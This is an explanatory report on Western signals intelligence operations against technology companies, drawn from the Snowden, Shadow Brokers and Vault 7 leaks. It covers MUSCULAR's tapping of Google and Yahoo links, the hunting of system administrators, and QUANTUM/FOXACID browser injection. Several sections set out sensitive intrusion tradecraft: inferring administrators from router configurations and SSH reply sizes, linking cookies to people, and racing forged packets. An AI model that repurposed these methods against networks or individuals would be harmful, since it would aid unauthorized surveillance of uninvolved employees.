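# Western signals intelligence operations against technology companies revealed by leaks

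## The agencies, the three leaks and what a leaked document can prove

Signals intelligence is intelligence gathered by intercepting communications or by breaking into the systems that carry and store them. Between 2013 and 2017, three large leaks showed how American and British agencies gathered it, and how often they reached a target through a technology company's network, products, engineers or parcels to customers. Some of those companies were American, and others were in allied countries. The leaked files are probably still the most detailed public evidence of what a well-funded state can do to a company that is trying to keep it out, which now matters to the laboratories building advanced AI.

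### The agencies and how they collect

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency, and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is its British counterpart. Both belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance in which the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence and much of the work of gathering it.

Passive interception means copying traffic as it crosses a cable, a satellite link or a radio channel. The agency needs access to a point on the route but leaves nothing on the target's machines, so the target has almost no chance of noticing. The agency gets only the traffic that passes that point. If the sender encrypted the message, the agency may learn little beyond who contacted whom, and when.

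Hacking, which the agencies call "computer network exploitation", means breaking into the computer itself. A hacker can reach files that are never sent over a network, and can read messages before the sender's computer encrypts them. But hacking leaves traces that a defender may find. At the time of the leaks, the NSA's hackers worked in a unit named Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which the House Intelligence Committee described as responsible for such operations.

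The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is not a signals intelligence agency and has traditionally recruited people to hand over secrets, but it also has hackers in its Center for Cyber Intelligence. Developers there built tools for, among other things, operations involving a person who already had access to the target's network, according to the Department of Justice in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The CIA's tools belong beside the NSA's because they show what an agency can do when it combines software with human access, and because they worked on the same companies' products. Fortune (2017) listed iPhones, Android phones, Windows computers and Samsung televisions among the devices that, by WikiLeaks' account, the CIA could compromise.

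### Some terms

An exploit is a technique or program that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The agencies can use the term more loosely. A footnote in the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) applies "zero-day" to exploits for any vulnerability that is unknown or unpatched, which would include flaws that the maker knew about but had not fixed.

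An exploit gives the agency access to a device. An implant is the software or hardware that the agency then secretly places in the device to keep that access. Some implants sit in the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device below the operating system. These implants can survive when the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls everything, and ordinary antivirus programs mostly cannot detect them because they run on top of the operating system.

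Encryption in transit scrambles data while it moves between machines, which protects it from someone who is only listening on the line. Encryption at rest scrambles data on a disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read it. Neither helps much against an implant on a running computer, because the computer has to decrypt the data to use it.

### The Snowden documents

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA as an employee of outside contractors. In late March 2012 he became a systems administrator at the agency's center in Hawaii and soon began hoarding documents from its internal networks. With his boss's approval, he wrote a program named Heartbeat, which gathered files from two classified networks for the Hawaii staff to read. Nearly all the documents he later disclosed came to him through Heartbeat, he wrote in his 2019 memoir, as quoted in *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing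 all the Snowden files* (2026). In April 2013 he changed jobs to get more sensitive material that Heartbeat could not reach.

The House Intelligence Committee gave a harsher account in its *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). It said that Snowden obtained colleagues' security credentials by misleading them, searched their personal drives and removed more than 1.5 million documents. Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the dispute. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. For the co-workers' accounts, they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others. The Intercept (2016), the news site that did much of the later reporting on the files, noted that critics quickly challenged several of the committee's claims.

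The figure of 1.5 million is an estimate of what Snowden took, and journalists received less. Libroot's *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026) reports that about 50,000 documents went to the filmmaker Laura Poitras and the reporter Barton Gellman in May 2013, and that The Guardian later put its own set at around 58,000. Glenn Greenwald, who with Poitras holds a full copy, spoke in 2023 of "hundreds of thousands of documents, if not more", and outsiders have no way to reconcile these numbers.

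The Guardian ran the first story on 6 June 2013. Over the next six years, news outlets published mostly briefing slides, internal reports, wiki pages, newsletters and budget documents, and very little software. By the latest count, they published 813 documents alongside 294 stories, and The Intercept added 2,142 editions of an internal NSA newsletter. These roughly 3,000 documents and newsletters are equivalent to about 6 percent of the 50,000 documents in the May 2013 handover, or 0.2 percent of the committee's figure.

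Libroot, an anonymous volunteer collective, found that no news outlet, journalist or institution has published a document from the Snowden archive since 29 May 2019, yet Poitras said in 2022 that there was "still more to report". The Guardian published its last document in February 2014 and Der Spiegel in January 2015, and The New York Times and ProPublica had finished by the end of August 2015. The Intercept closed its archive in March 2019 and released a final batch that May. Files that were once public have begun to vanish from the websites of The Washington Post and The Guardian. Libroot responded on 19 November 2026 by launching the Snowchive, a downloadable collection of every Snowden document published so far.

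### The Shadow Brokers files

On 15 August 2016 an unknown person or group using the name Shadow Brokers announced an auction of NSA "cyber weapons" and put a first archive online. It was small, 301 megabytes according to IBTimes UK's *New Snowden documents confirm leaked cyberweapons do belong to the NSA*, but it held working tools, many for breaking into firewalls made by companies such as Cisco and Juniper. The public had never had full copies of the NSA's offensive software. More releases followed until September 2017. The 14 April 2017 release contained Windows exploits and top secret slides on operations against two firms that connect banks to the SWIFT payment network. The newest file in the whole collection dates from 18 October 2013.

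How the tools got out is still unsettled. Snowden suggested at the time that an NSA hacker had left them on a staging server, an outside machine that the agency uses to launch attacks, and that a rival had found them there. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2017) guessed that Russia was responsible. He reasoned that somebody had stolen the files in 2013, held them for three years and then wanted the world to know, as a state might.

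*Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?* (2017), an analysis on the weblog Electrospaces.net, points instead to an insider, arguing that nobody would keep top secret briefing slides on a staging server. This is a good argument against the staging server as the only source but a weaker one for an insider, since an outsider who had got into an employee's computer could have found slides there too. A later update to the analysis cites a blogger's 2020 report that the same internet address had been used to log into both an early Shadow Brokers site and an account of Guccifer 2.0, a persona involved in leaking documents that Russian military intelligence had hacked. If the report is right, it is evidence about who published the files but does not show who stole them. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in a CCDCOE legal reference work, also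 leaves the origin of the files open.

### Vault 7

WikiLeaks published the first part of Vault 7 on 7 March 2017. In its press release, reprinted by Common Dreams as *Vault 7* (2017), WikiLeaks said this part contained 8,761 documents and files from an isolated network at the CIA's headquarters in Langley, Virginia. By November it had made 26 releases, the last of which, named Vault 8, consisted of source code. Most of the material is user guides, developers' notes and pages from a shared wiki, and reads like a software firm's internal documentation.

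The origin of these files is much clearer. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the backups of his unit's development network on 20 April 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks. The CIA's task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network was not set up to record what its users did. For the same reason, the agency did not learn of the theft until almost a year later, from WikiLeaks.

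A few important documents belong to none of these three leaks. On 29 December 2013 Der Spiegel published the ANT catalog, a 50-page NSA catalog of hacking and eavesdropping devices that probably dates from 2008. Der Spiegel never credited it to Snowden, though readers often do, and *Leaked documents that were not attributed to Snowden* (2015) lists it among the papers of an unidentified "second source". Several TAO presentations that the magazine published the same day may have come from the same person.

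### What a leaked document can prove

The files are, with few exceptions, genuine, although authenticity alone does not show that an operation happened. The best evidence that they are genuine comes from The Intercept (2016), which compared two of the leaks. A draft NSA manual from the Snowden archive contains instructions for operators to track one program, SECONDDATE, with the 16-character string "ace02468bdf13579", and the same string appears in 14 of the Shadow Brokers' files. The manual was still unpublished, so a forger would have needed access to Snowden's files or the NSA's own to know the string.

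Agency staff often write slides for the people who decide next year's budget. In an April 2013 program review, an NSA team reported that it had used SECONDDATE, which redirects a target's web browser to a server that infects it, against Pakistan's national telecommunications company and a Lebanese internet provider. The team said the Lebanese operation had yielded more than 100 megabytes of data on a Hezbollah unit. The Intercept used the word "boasts" to describe these claims. The named targets and the stated amount of data make them much more credible than a general statement of capability, but they are still a team's account of its own success.

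Plans need even more caution. The Vault 7 files contain notes on vehicle control systems, and The Conversation reported only that the CIA "was looking at" infecting them. The notes are evidence that the agency was interested, but not that anyone ever infected a car. A finished tool proves that the agency had a capability, but rarely proves whom the agency used it against. Even a company's name on a slide can mislead. One NSA training presentation shows a target's browser being hijacked on the way to CNN.com, but CNN is just an example of a website that people visit.

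The leaked documents are also all at least ten years old. Nearly all the NSA and GCHQ documents predate the middle of 2013, the Shadow Brokers' files stop in October 2013, and the CIA's stop in March 2016. The agencies and the companies have both had a decade to improve since then, so any claim about the present needs other evidence.

Editors chose which documents to publish, so a company's absence from the published files is weak evidence that the agencies left it alone. The Intercept (2016) said its reporters examined each document, removed the names of junior staff and details that could seriously harm innocent people, and gave the NSA a chance to comment. Parsons recalls in *The SIGINT Summaries*, a researcher's guide to the files, that some very interesting documents were never published, on national security grounds. Editors also differed in what they withheld. Libroot's *Going Through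 Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026) compares two versions of one interview with an NSA hacker. Der Spiegel had blacked out a passage about turning a computer's Wi-Fi card into a beacon that gives away its location, but a journalist later showed that passage on a conference screen.

Evidence from outside the documents helps to different degrees. For the question of whether an agency really got into a particular system, a reasonable order, strongest first, is this:

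1. Malware found on victims' machines. It proves that somebody broke in, and a match with a leaked tool suggests who. *Leaked documents that were not attributed to Snowden* records a press report connecting the Shadow Brokers' files of April 2017 with Stuxnet, the sabotage program used against Iran, which researchers had been taking apart since 2010.
2. Official admissions. These are rare, and worth most when the officials did not expect the public to read them. The CIA's task force wrote its report on Vault 7 for internal use, and conceded in it that the published documents revealed the agency's methods. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden, in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, explained that he obtained a redacted excerpt only because the report had become evidence in a trial. Such an admission usually confirms the files and stays silent about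 the targets.
3. Court cases. Lawyers on the other side get to attack the evidence, which is a real advantage. But governments prosecute leakers, so the facts that a court establishes tend to be about the leak. Schulte's conviction in 2022 confirmed where Vault 7 came from, and identified no company that the CIA had broken into.
4. Company statements. A company is a good witness to flaws in its own products. When Cisco checked the first Shadow Brokers files, as Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, noted, it found several flaws that it had patched years earlier and one that was new to it. On whether anybody has broken into its network, a company is a much poorer witness. It has customers to reassure, and it may honestly not know.

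## Tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers

In an operation code-named MUSCULAR, the NSA and GCHQ copied traffic from the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centers. Neither company appears to have known about this before reporters called in October 2013, as Digital Trends noted. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani revealed the operation in The Washington Post on 30 October 2013, drawing on Snowden's documents and interviews with officials. Their article is among the prize-winning work in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post*. As far as the documents show, the agencies intercepted the traffic passively, at a point where the companies had assumed nobody could, and needed no exploit or implant on the companies' machines.

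### Why the traffic was readable

Google and Yahoo served hundreds of millions of users from data centers on four continents. Storing each account in more than one place protected it from events such as a fire and made pages load faster for distant users. The companies synchronized the centers over thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable, so an email between two Americans at home in Ohio could cross a foreign country. Yahoo's network sometimes sent a user's whole archive, including years of messages and attachments, from one center to another.

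Encryption protected a Gmail message only from the user's browser to a Google server at the edge of the company's network. The server decrypted the message, which could then travel on as plain text. Most of the traffic between Google's data centers was unencrypted at the time, according to *Google 'outraged' over NSA datacentre hack*, a report on Telecoms.com. Google had encrypted all its users' email connections in 2010, but Yahoo did not plan to start until January 2014.

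The companies had reasons to trust these links. They had bought or leased cables for their exclusive use and paid extra for lines that were supposed to be more secure, and Google protected its buildings with guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. Encrypting this much traffic also takes equipment and processing time, which is hard to justify for a line that a company considers part of its own premises. But long-distance cables pass through other companies' buildings and other countries' territory, where Google's building security did not protect them.

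An NSA presentation on "Google Cloud Exploitation" includes a hand-drawn sketch of the weak point. Where the "Public Internet" meets the "Google Cloud", somebody has written that encryption is "added and removed here!" and drawn a smiley face. Google's own server, not the NSA, routinely removed the encryption there, so an eavesdropper on the inner side of the server had no encryption to break. Two engineers with close ties to Google swore when they saw the drawing, and one told the reporters that he hoped they would publish it.

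### From the cable to the NSA

GCHQ operated the tap from a point on British territory, according to a university archive's description of the NSA's *Special Source Operations* (2013), a set of slides on MUSCULAR. The archive dates the slides to January 2010. If that is right, the program was at least three years old when Snowden handed over his files.

Exactly where and how the agencies attached their equipment is still unknown, as Gellman told PBS in *NSA use spying laws to tap into Yahoo Google traffic*. The best guess is probably a telecommunications company's building. An earlier Washington Post article reported that the NSA collected email address books abroad through secret arrangements with foreign telecommunications companies, or with allied agencies that controlled facilities on the main data routes. The NSA's slides on that program list DS-200B, the agency's designator for the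 MUSCULAR site, as a source. The Post's opening statement that the NSA had "broken into" the links may therefore be misleading, since a cooperative cable operator would have made a break-in unnecessary.

From the cable, the data went through four stages:

1. GCHQ copied the entire flow into a buffer, which could hold three to five days of traffic before new data replaced the old.
2. Custom-built NSA software unpacked the data. Google and Yahoo used their own formats inside their networks, so the agency's engineers had to work out each format and write a decoder for it.
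3. Filters then sorted the results. "Defeat" rules threw away material of no intelligence value, such as the output of the crawler with which Google indexes the web. "Select" rules picked out what the agency wanted with the help of selectors, which are search terms such as an email address. The British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 selectors, more than twice as many as it was using with the companies' compelled cooperation under PRISM, the program described below.
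4. The system forwarded what was left to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Content went into a database named PINWALE, in which the site had an allowance of 60 gigabytes a day in early 2013.

In the 30 days to 9 January 2013, this process sent 181,280,466 new records to Fort Meade, about 6 million a day or 70 a second. A record could be the content of a message or only the metadata showing who wrote to whom and when, so the total is not a count of people or emails. As Gellman and Soltani pointed out, it is too large to be easily explained by searches for the NSA's 100,000 selectors. Each search term would have had to produce 60 records every day. The agency was probably collecting a lot of metadata without specific targets, and its documents on the operation use the phrases "full take" and "bulk access".

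The NSA's *Content Acquisition Optimization* (2013) reports that the site supplied 311,113 address books on 10 January 2012, half of the total from the five access points listed for that day. The slide does not distinguish the companies' internal links from ordinary connections between users and their email providers, so some of the address books may have come from those connections.

### The Yahoo mailboxes

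In July 2012, Yahoo began transferring entire email accounts in its own format, NArchive. The tap collected them, and by February 2013 they accounted for 15 of the site's 60 gigabytes a day. These details come from speaker's notes in the NSA's internal *Special Operations Weekly* (2013), in an edition the ACLU (2013) lists under 14 March.

NSA staff could read Yahoo's internal traffic, including a proprietary format, but they did not know why the company was moving the mailboxes. They wondered whether the account holders had moved or whether Yahoo was backing up its overseas servers in the United States, and they could not predict which account would come next. Evidently the people running the collection had nobody inside Yahoo to ask.

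The mailboxes had one real advantage over the webmail that the NSA usually intercepted: they included attachments. But in a sample of about 10,000 messages, nearly 60 percent dated from more than six months before collection, and 154 were over five years old. Analysts in several offices complained that the material was "diluting" their work. On 25 February 2013 the collection managers asked for agreement to stop forwarding content older than six months. The old mail would stay in the site's own store, where analysts could still search it for new targets, and metadata extraction would continue as before. The March edition lists an "NArchive throttle update" among the system highlights, so the managers seem to have received agreement.

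A similar flood had occurred in the fall of 2011, when an unknown hacker took over an Iranian target's Yahoo account and used it to send spam. The traffic that British intelligence was collecting for the NSA rose sharply, and after nine days the NSA stopped collecting the Iranian's contact book and several others as an emergency measure. One internal briefing said the agency should keep what it needed, instead of following the habit it described as "Order one of everything off the menu". In both cases the agency had more access than it could use, because storage and analysts' time were limited.

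### The evidence and the denials

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, responded to the first article by saying that the Post had "misstated facts, mischaracterized NSA's activities, and drawn erroneous inferences about those operations". He did not say which facts. On 4 November the newspaper published further documents, which The Verge, in *New evidence surfaces that NSA and GHCQ tapped into Google and Yahoo* (2013), described as close to a smoking gun. They showed the NSA holding data in forms that existed only inside the two companies' networks:

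- Google's remote procedure calls, the messages with which its servers contact and identify one another;
- details of Gaia, the system with which Google checks its users' identities;
- instructions for unpacking Yahoo's NArchive format.

The NSA's *SSO Collection Optimization* (2013) shows an example of the Google data on a slide headed "Serendipity - New Protocols". The NSA labeled the capture "Internal server-to-server authentication", and the word "gaia" recurs in the text. Google and Yahoo had not confirmed the finding, so the Post relied on outside analysts who knew the two networks. The same slides also list "defeat" filters for discarding Google traffic, including one for Bigtable, a database that Google then used only in-house. The NSA would need that filter only if it was collecting Bigtable traffic.

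I think it's fair to treat the source of the data as established.

The documents are less clear about the method, because a hacked server inside Google could have yielded the same formats. But a cable tap fits the rest of the evidence better. GCHQ's buffer took in whole data flows, and the March 2013 highlights mention a "minor circuit move" at MUSCULAR, which sounds like a change to a telecommunications line.

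The NSA's denial was narrower than Clapper's. Digital Trends reported that a spokesperson called it "not true" that the agency gathered "vast quantities of U.S. persons' data from this type of collection". The agency also denied using its presidential authority to get around the law. It thus disputed how much of the data belonged to Americans and the motive attributed to it, but did not contradict the central claim that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic from inside Google's and Yahoo's networks. White House officials "declined to confirm, deny or explain" the operation, according to the Post, as relayed by Vermont Public in *Report NSA has broken into Google and Yahoo data centers* (2013).

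The two sides differed little even on the amount of American data involved. The Post wrote that the tap meant the NSA could collect from hundreds of millions of accounts, many of them American, but acknowledged that it was unclear how much American data the agency actually collected and kept. EFF, the digital rights group, likewise said that there was no way to know exactly whose data the agencies had intercepted.

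Yahoo said it had "not given access to our data centers" to any government agency. That was probably true, but it didn't address the tapping, because the agencies took the data as it traveled between data centers. Google had already begun encrypting its internal links before the Post approached it, and that encryption blocked this kind of tap.

### Two legal routes to the same companies

The NSA already had a lawful way to get data from Google and Yahoo. Under PRISM, it sent selectors for foreign targets and the companies had to hand over the matching data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the legal basis for PRISM, let the government target foreigners abroad through American providers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but not each target, as the Congressional Research Service explains in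 *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The NSA's legal authority for MUSCULAR was Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that defines the basic powers of the intelligence agencies. FISA restricts electronic surveillance that targets Americans or takes place on American soil, so it did not cover a tap in Britain aimed at foreigners. The NSA therefore needed no court's approval, and the companies received no order that they could challenge. The agency could also presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. It still had to follow rules approved by the Attorney General for handling Americans' data, but oversight came almost entirely from within the executive branch. A senior staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee told the Post that the committee was "far less aware" of operations under the order.

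The cables' location made a large legal difference. In 2011 the surveillance court learned that the NSA was using similar methods on cables inside the United States, though on a much smaller scale. Judge John Bates ruled that the program violated FISA and was inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

It is less clear whether the NSA went abroad to avoid such rulings. John Schindler, a former NSA chief analyst who often defended the agency, thought it would obviously prefer looser rules where it could have them. The mailbox notes give some support to the suspicion that the two routes overlapped, because they record that collection under FISA would retrieve "the exact same data" on demand. But that applies only to accounts the NSA has already identified. A tap also lets analysts search for people they do not yet know about, without any company learning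 whom they are looking for.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection under it continues because the court had approved it in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the government has asked Congress to restore the law, and that as of 18 November lawmakers had not decided whether to include it in the annual defense bill. Without a renewal, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose data it wants to collect inside the United States.

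The lapse of Section 702 does not reduce an agency's authority to tap cables abroad. Section 702 let the government compel American providers to help, and MUSCULAR did not require Google's or Yahoo's help. If anything, losing Section 702 would make overseas collection more valuable. In June 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to seek other ways to collect on the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

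## Finding and targeting system administrators and engineers

NSA staff who read Yahoo's internal traffic from a cable tap could not tell why the company was moving its users' mailboxes, though Yahoo's engineers presumably knew. Other leaked documents describe how the NSA and GCHQ targeted the system administrators and network engineers who keep a company's equipment running. The agencies wanted the passwords, network diagrams and access that came with the job, and did not suspect these employees of anything.

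### The reasoning in "I hunt sys admins"

On 12 December 2012, a network specialist in the NSA's Signals Intelligence Directorate began a series of posts on an internal agency discussion board, with titles such as "I hunt sys admins". The Intercept (2014) published the posts from Snowden's files and withheld the specialist's name.

He wrote that administrators "generally are not my end target". The end target was an extremist or a government official who used the network the administrator ran. The NSA could not collect everywhere, so when a target turned up on a network it did not cover, it needed a way in. Attacking the routers directly was often difficult because the attacker needed to know the network's layout, the passwords, and the addresses from which each router would accept a login. The administrator already had all of this, which the author called the "keys to the kingdom".

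He gave the example of a target with a mobile phone. The NSA might happen to intercept some of the target's calls, but from inside the phone company it could see which tower the phone was using at any moment and monitor everything the phone sent.

The files on an administrator's computer were also valuable in themselves. They might include network maps, passwords in text files, and lists of customers and their assigned internet addresses. The author also wanted the administrator's emails with the companies that connected the network to the rest of the internet. If they showed which fiber-optic cables the network used, he could look for its traffic in the data the NSA was already collecting from those cables.

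The author mostly relied on QUANTUM, a set of techniques for infecting a chosen person's browser, to get into the administrator's computer. He thought spam had become unreliable because people had grown wary of it. QUANTUM identified the target's traffic by a selector, such as an account name. The administrator's work address was usually unsuitable because it tended to be hosted on the company's own network, so the author wanted a personal webmail or Facebook account. The hardest part was finding out which account belonged to the person who ran a particular router.

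### From a router to a person

His first solution used telnet, an old, unencrypted method of logging into equipment remotely. The NSA's DISCOROUTE tool gathered router configuration files from intercepted telnet sessions. A careful administrator sets a router to accept logins from only a few addresses, and the configuration file lists them, so anyone who reads the file learns which addresses the administrators probably use. The author proposed searching the NSA's records for people who had recently logged into Hotmail, Yahoo or Facebook from those addresses, and demonstrated the first steps on a router in Kenya that he had picked at random.

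Many administrators use SSH instead, which encrypts the session. An eavesdropper cannot read the configuration file but can still see how much data the router sends back. The router sends only a few short prompts after a failed login, but it also sends the output of every command after a successful one. A long reply therefore suggests that the person logging in had the right password. The author would then look for personal accounts used from that person's address around the same time. He kept the time window short because the internet provider might reassign the address to another customer the next day.

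GCHQ had started on the same problem earlier. At a Five Eyes conference in 2009, the agencies' network analysts received a challenge to automate the detection of network operations centers, the offices from which engineers run a network. GCHQ's *Automated NOC detection* (2011), a presentation by the head of its Network Analysis Centre and a colleague from the Canadian agency, CSEC, describes four sources of evidence:

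1. Router configuration files. GCHQ's answer to the challenge was NOCTURNAL SURGE, an "early prototype" that read the lists of permitted addresses, much as the NSA author later suggested.
2. Connection records. Analysts often lacked a complete configuration file, but they had metadata showing which addresses exchanged traffic with a router, and over which protocol. An address that exchanges management messages with routers may well belong to the operations center.
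3. Telnet sessions. Strangers also try to guess routers' passwords, so the analysts looked for a successful login followed by commands.
4. Port scans. A program named HACIENDA probed ranges of addresses to find machines running the services that an operations center needs.

HACIENDA sent each address a request to connect and recorded which services answered. It also saved any text they sent back, which often reveals the software and its version. iTnews' *British spy agency attempts mammoth hack* reported that GCHQ had scanned 27 countries completely and five partially, and that the countries' names were blanked out in the published slides. *NSA/GCHQ*, by Kirsch, Grothoff and colleagues, says GCHQ shared the results with the rest of the Five Eyes. It also notes that by 2013 a free program could scan the whole IPv4 internet in under an hour from a single PC. Almost anyone could therefore do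 this kind of scanning, unlike intercepting administrators' traffic on international cables.

GCHQ's presentation puts scanning last and notes that the results needed "additional logic" before analysts could be confident in them. An open port indicates what a machine does but doesn't identify the person using it. The agencies also used HACIENDA to find computers abroad that they could take over and use to hide the origin of their attacks. In February 2010, 24 analysts found more than 3,000 candidates in one working day.

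Judging by GCHQ's slides, PENTAHO was probably the commercial data-analysis software of that name, which both GCHQ and CSEC used to model their methods. The Intercept described it as a Canadian tool similar to NOCTURNAL SURGE. In March 2011, GCHQ analysts visited CSEC to see whether they could model NOCTURNAL SURGE in PENTAHO and then build it into OLYMPIA, which CSEC's *And They Said to the Titans* (2012) called its "Network Knowledge Engine". CSEC's method started from a country, while GCHQ's started from an "AS", a network under a single operator's control, which is convenient for someone interested in one company.

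These methods produced addresses that engineers probably used, but no names. To find the names, GCHQ used MUTANT BROTH, a store of the cookies it had intercepted over the previous six months. A cookie is a small file that a website places on a visitor's computer and that the browser sends back with each request, so that the site can recognize the computer. GCHQ's *Target Detection Identifiers* (2009) describes such identifiers as "unique and persistent" for a user or a machine. One Yahoo cookie, for example, identified the account, and another identified the computer. An analyst could enter an address to find the accounts that people had used there, or enter an account to find its addresses. Analysts could search more than 18 billion records from one six-month period, The Intercept (2015) reported. GCHQ used the system to find the Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn accounts of three engineers at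 the Belgian telecommunications company Belgacom.

The GCHQ presentation's examples are unencrypted web requests. If a website encrypted its pages, an eavesdropper on the cable could not read the cookies.

### Private accounts, home connections and blameless people

An engineer's private account was more useful to the agencies than his work account. It usually belongs to one person, while a whole office may share an internet address. Its traffic crosses the public internet to a large company's servers, where an agency has a good chance of seeing it, whereas internal mail may never leave the building. If an engineer checks the same webmail at work and at home, an agency that has linked the account to his office can also recognize him on his home connection, where his employer's security staff cannot see what happens to his computer. GCHQ also used cookies to work out when and where people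 were most active online.

If an administrator logs into a router from home, the agency picks out his home IP address as an administrator's, and its search for accounts linked to that address may turn up his family's as well as his own.

Such mistakes were likely. The NSA author wrote only of "probable" administrators and openly said that his method rested on assumptions. The Intercept noted that his posts mention no safeguard for Americans who work on foreign networks, although the NSA is not allowed to deliberately target Americans without specific authorization. An NSA spokeswoman replied that the rules required information to be "in support of a valid foreign intelligence requirement". That rule does little to protect an innocent administrator, since the requirement can concern someone else who uses the network.

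GCHQ judged metadata less intrusive than the content of messages, so its rules let analysts look up people in MUTANT BROTH, even people in Britain, without further authorization after typing a short justification.

The posts' author later left the NSA for the cybersecurity industry. When The Intercept (2016) asked how he would feel if somebody used the same reasoning against him, he answered, "There is no real safe, sacred ground on the internet," and added that every country spies. He assumed that foreign intelligence services might be interested in him too.

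### How far this was agency practice

The posts alone are weak evidence of NSA policy. The author introduced their best-known idea, a "master list" of the personal accounts of administrators around the world, with an invitation to "dream-land". He thought such a list was possible, "at least kinda partially", but somebody still had to write the program to compile it. He was a network analyst, one step removed from breaking into individual computers. The posts don't show whether TAO ever had the list or how many administrators it hacked. The posts are much better evidence of the author's own work. He wrote that when a target appeared on a new network, one of his first goals was often to get into the administrators' computers. He also mentioned in passing that hacking routers had been "good business" for the NSA and its partners for some time.

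The evidence about GCHQ is stronger. Its analysts were responding to a challenge set at an allied conference, and the head of a unit presented the results. The last part of the presentation explains how to find an operations center's staff in MUTANT BROTH in order to attack them with QUANTUM. The Canadian and Australian agencies had both adopted one of GCHQ's network analysis database designs. According to The Intercept, GCHQ also kept special databases of the computers that engineers and administrators used in operations centers worldwide. Parsons's *GCHQ Summaries* describes an undated overview of the agency's hacking that includes attacks on network infrastructure through administrators' machines.

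GCHQ built MUTANT BROTH to follow internet users in general, so its existence is only weak evidence that the agency routinely targeted engineers. But GCHQ used it to look for employees of at least two companies, Belgacom and the SIM card maker Gemalto. Targeting engineers was probably established practice at GCHQ by 2011, though parts of the automation were still prototypes. The documents support a more limited conclusion about the NSA, that at least one analyst regularly worked this way and the agency had the data and tools to do it on a larger scale.

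### What the head of TAO said in public

Rob Joyce, who became chief of TAO four months after the posts, gave a rare public talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference in San Francisco on 27 January 2016. *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016) was advertised on the conference page as advice on frustrating people like him. He divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, first entry, securing lasting access, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting the data.

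Joyce's account of reconnaissance resembled the posts. TAO's hackers identify the key personnel and email accounts, according to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). They look for weak points among staff who work from home or bring in unauthorized devices, and they benefit when administrators leave passwords in scripts. Joyce attributed their success to "knowing that network better than the people who set it up", as quoted in Ferran's *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (2016).

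He also said that the first computer his hackers reach is seldom the one they need, and that few things frustrated them more than knowing where the data was and having no path to it. An administrator's credentials can provide that path, and logging in with a valid password does not require exploiting a software flaw at that point. This fits his claim that states seldom need zero-days to get into large corporate networks, because persistence and easier methods usually work.

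Joyce had reasons to be selective. He described phishing, infected websites and unpatched software, which every defender already knew about. But *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016) points out that he did not mention inserting malicious code into ordinary internet traffic, the method that QUANTUM uses and that the posts' author relied on most. Bruce Schneier, quoted by eWeek, found the talk full of good information but suspected that the NSA gave the advice because it believed its own attacks were too sophisticated for such defenses to hinder much.

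Joyce recommended segmenting networks, limiting access to people who need it, watching for unusual use of credentials, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. A second proof makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does less against an implant on the administrator's computer, because the intruder can wait for the administrator to log in and then use the open session.

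## QUANTUM and FOXACID: infecting a chosen browser from inside the network

The NSA analyst who hunted administrators wanted their webmail and Facebook accounts because QUANTUM could recognize those accounts in passing traffic. QUANTUM is the NSA's family of techniques for adding forged packets to other people's internet connections. The forged packet usually sends the target's browser to FOXACID, a set of NSA servers that try to infect the computer. Loading an ordinary web page is enough, so the target doesn't have to open an attachment or click on a strange link. *A Close Look at the NSA's Most Powerful Internet Attack Tool* (Weaver, 2014) concluded from the leaked slides that QUANTUM had become the agency's preferred way of breaking into computers over the internet.

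### A race between two replies

A web server sends a page to a browser in packets, each with a sequence number that tells the receiving computer where it belongs. If two packets arrive with the same number, the computer keeps the first and discards the second as a duplicate. Without encryption, nothing in a packet proves who sent it. *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015), an analysis by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, explains that a forger needs only the right addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, all of which are in the browser's own request.

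The attack has four steps:

1. A sensor on a cable, satellite or microwave link inspects passing packets for a selector, such as the cookie that identifies a particular Yahoo account.
2. When it finds one, it alerts a control system named TURBINE, which decides whether to attack and composes a reply.
3. A "shooter", a machine on the open internet running one of TAO's implants, sends the reply with the web server's address as a false return address.
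4. If the forged reply arrives before the real one, the browser accepts it.

This is a man-on-the-side attack, since the attacker can read traffic and add to it but cannot stop the original packets. A man-in-the-middle attacker, whose equipment all the traffic has to pass through, could drop the genuine reply and would not have to get a forged one to the browser first. But that equipment has to keep up with all the traffic. In an earlier essay hosted by EFF, Weaver pointed out that a man-on-the-side system tolerates failure much better, because if it falls behind, it misses a few targets but doesn't interrupt the traffic.

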